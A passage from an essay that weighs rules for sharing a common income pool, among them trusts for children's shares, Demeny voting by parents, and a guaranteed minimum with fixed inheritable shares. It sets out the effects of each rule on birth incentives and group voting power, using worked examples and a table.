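An adult-only count also favours older populations. About half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with about 15% of Italians, so Nigeria would receive roughly 40% less per resident than Italy. The rule would give countries a reason to prefer adult immigrants to families with children, and countries with young populations a reason to argue for a lower age limit.

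### Holding a child's share in trust

When a child's share is held in trust, the child counts from birth but the parents can't use the money. This leaves them little financial reason to have a child, beyond the hope that the child will help them later. A dividend of $10,000 a year would add up to $180,000 by age 18, before interest, so some parents might borrow in anticipation of it.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has used such a system since the 1990s. It divides part of its casino profits equally among its members and invests the children's payments for them. Members who had finished high school used to receive the whole sum at 18, which by the mid-2010s could be more than $100,000. The tribe later spread the payments over several years, with the last at age 25.

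US law also lets tribes give parents some of a child's casino money when the child needs it for health, education or welfare. A poor family may badly need that help, but each dollar released to parents restores a little of the incentive to have more children. A trust also does not slow the growth of a group's total, because the group's children still draw on the common pool from birth.

### Giving parents their children's votes

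Demeny voting has the opposite effect from an adult-only count, because parents cast an extra vote for each child. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested it in 1986, at the end of an article about low fertility, and hoped it would encourage people to have more children. He proposed to "let custodial parents exercise the children's voting rights until they come of age" (quoted in Corak 2012, *How to give children the vote*).

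Suppose two groups have 1,000 adults each, and couples in one have six children while couples in the other have one. In an ordinary election, each group has half the votes. Under Demeny voting, in which parents vote on behalf of their children, the group with larger families would have 4,000 of the 5,500 votes, or 73%. It would have them immediately, whether or not the children later agreed with their parents. Mitsutoki Shigeta, who reportedly hoped that his children would vote for him, could have used their votes while they were still young. In Israel, where more than half of Haredim are under 19, Demeny voting would raise the Haredi share of votes from about 9% to about 13% if everyone voted.

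The argument for Demeny voting is mainly about representing children, not about births. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) point out that children are 23% of American citizens and already count when officials draw electoral districts, yet their interests don't get proportional attention at the polls. Because parents look after those interests everywhere else, Kleinfeld and Sachs would trust them to cast votes for their children too. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that an adult-only count ignores children. It is less convincing where parents would use the extra votes to strengthen their religion or nation, because the children might disagree once they grew up.

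No country appears to have let parents vote on behalf of their children in national elections, so the effect on births is unknown. The Library of Congress's *Family Voting as a Solution to Low Fertility* (2018) reports that Germany's parliament rejected cross-party motions for the idea in 2003 and 2008. National Catholic Register's *Should Parents Vote on Behalf of Their Kids* reports that JD Vance, now the American vice-president, suggested in 2021 that parents should have more votes, but his office later called this a thought experiment.

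*Enfranchising children through proxy voting* (Boffa, Reggiani and colleagues, 2022) models the idea with voters who choose between a service that benefits them immediately and education, whose benefits come later. Births rise in the model because parents expect future governments to spend more on children, which seems a likelier motive for having a child than gaining one extra vote among millions.

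### A minimum for everyone and fixed shares of the rest

Many of these rules give a newborn either a full share or nothing. A compromise would give every living person a guaranteed minimum and divide the rest into fixed shares that people could inherit. Someone born after the fixed shares were handed out would still receive the minimum, but would bring the family much less than a full equal share.

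In the earlier example, 100 million people share $1 trillion a year equally, so a birth brings a household about $10,000 a year. If the rule guarantees everyone $2,000 a year, the minimum costs $200 billion, and the remaining $800 billion pays $8,000 to each of the original 100 million fixed shares. A newborn then brings the household $2,000 a year, a fifth of the original incentive.

A higher guarantee preserves more of the incentive and runs out sooner. The table assumes that the pool never grows.

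| Guaranteed minimum | Incentive left | Population that uses up the pool | Years to reach it at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 1 billion | 231 |
| $2,000 | 20% | 500 million | 162 |
| $5,000 | 50% | 200 million | 70 |
| $10,000 | 100% | 100 million | 0 |

If the population doubled every 20 years instead, the $2,000 guarantee would use up the whole pool in about 46 years. This would never happen if the pool grew at least as fast as the population, which is quite possible if AI keeps raising output. A fifth of the incentive may still have some effect on births, as Alaska's dividend, often near $2,000, seems to have had.

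Suppose the 100 million people belong to two groups of equal size, and one grows to 150 million while the other stays at 50 million. Under equal division, the growing group's share of the pool would rise from 50% to 75%. With the $2,000 guarantee, the minimum would cost $400 billion and each group would receive half of the remaining $600 billion, so the growing group would get 60% of the total. If it kept growing until the total population reached 500 million, the minimum would use up the whole pool, and the result would again be the same as equal division.

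Capping the total spent on the minimum would prevent this. If the cap were 20% of the pool, the growing group could never receive more than 60%, however large it became. But with 200 million people the minimum would fall to $1,000 each, and it would keep falling as the population grew. If the pool is fixed and the population keeps growing, the rule can't indefinitely guarantee each person a set amount while also protecting the fixed shares.

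As with a closed list, people born later could eventually outnumber the original holders and vote to change the rule. Here, they could raise the minimum until almost nothing was left for the fixed shares.

The compromise is also much less useful for votes than for income. If it assigned 20% of the total weight by head and 80% in fixed shares, the group that grew from 50 million to 150 million would have 55% of the weight. Going from 50% to 55% would be a modest gain in income, but with 55% of the votes the group could decide everything under majority rule.
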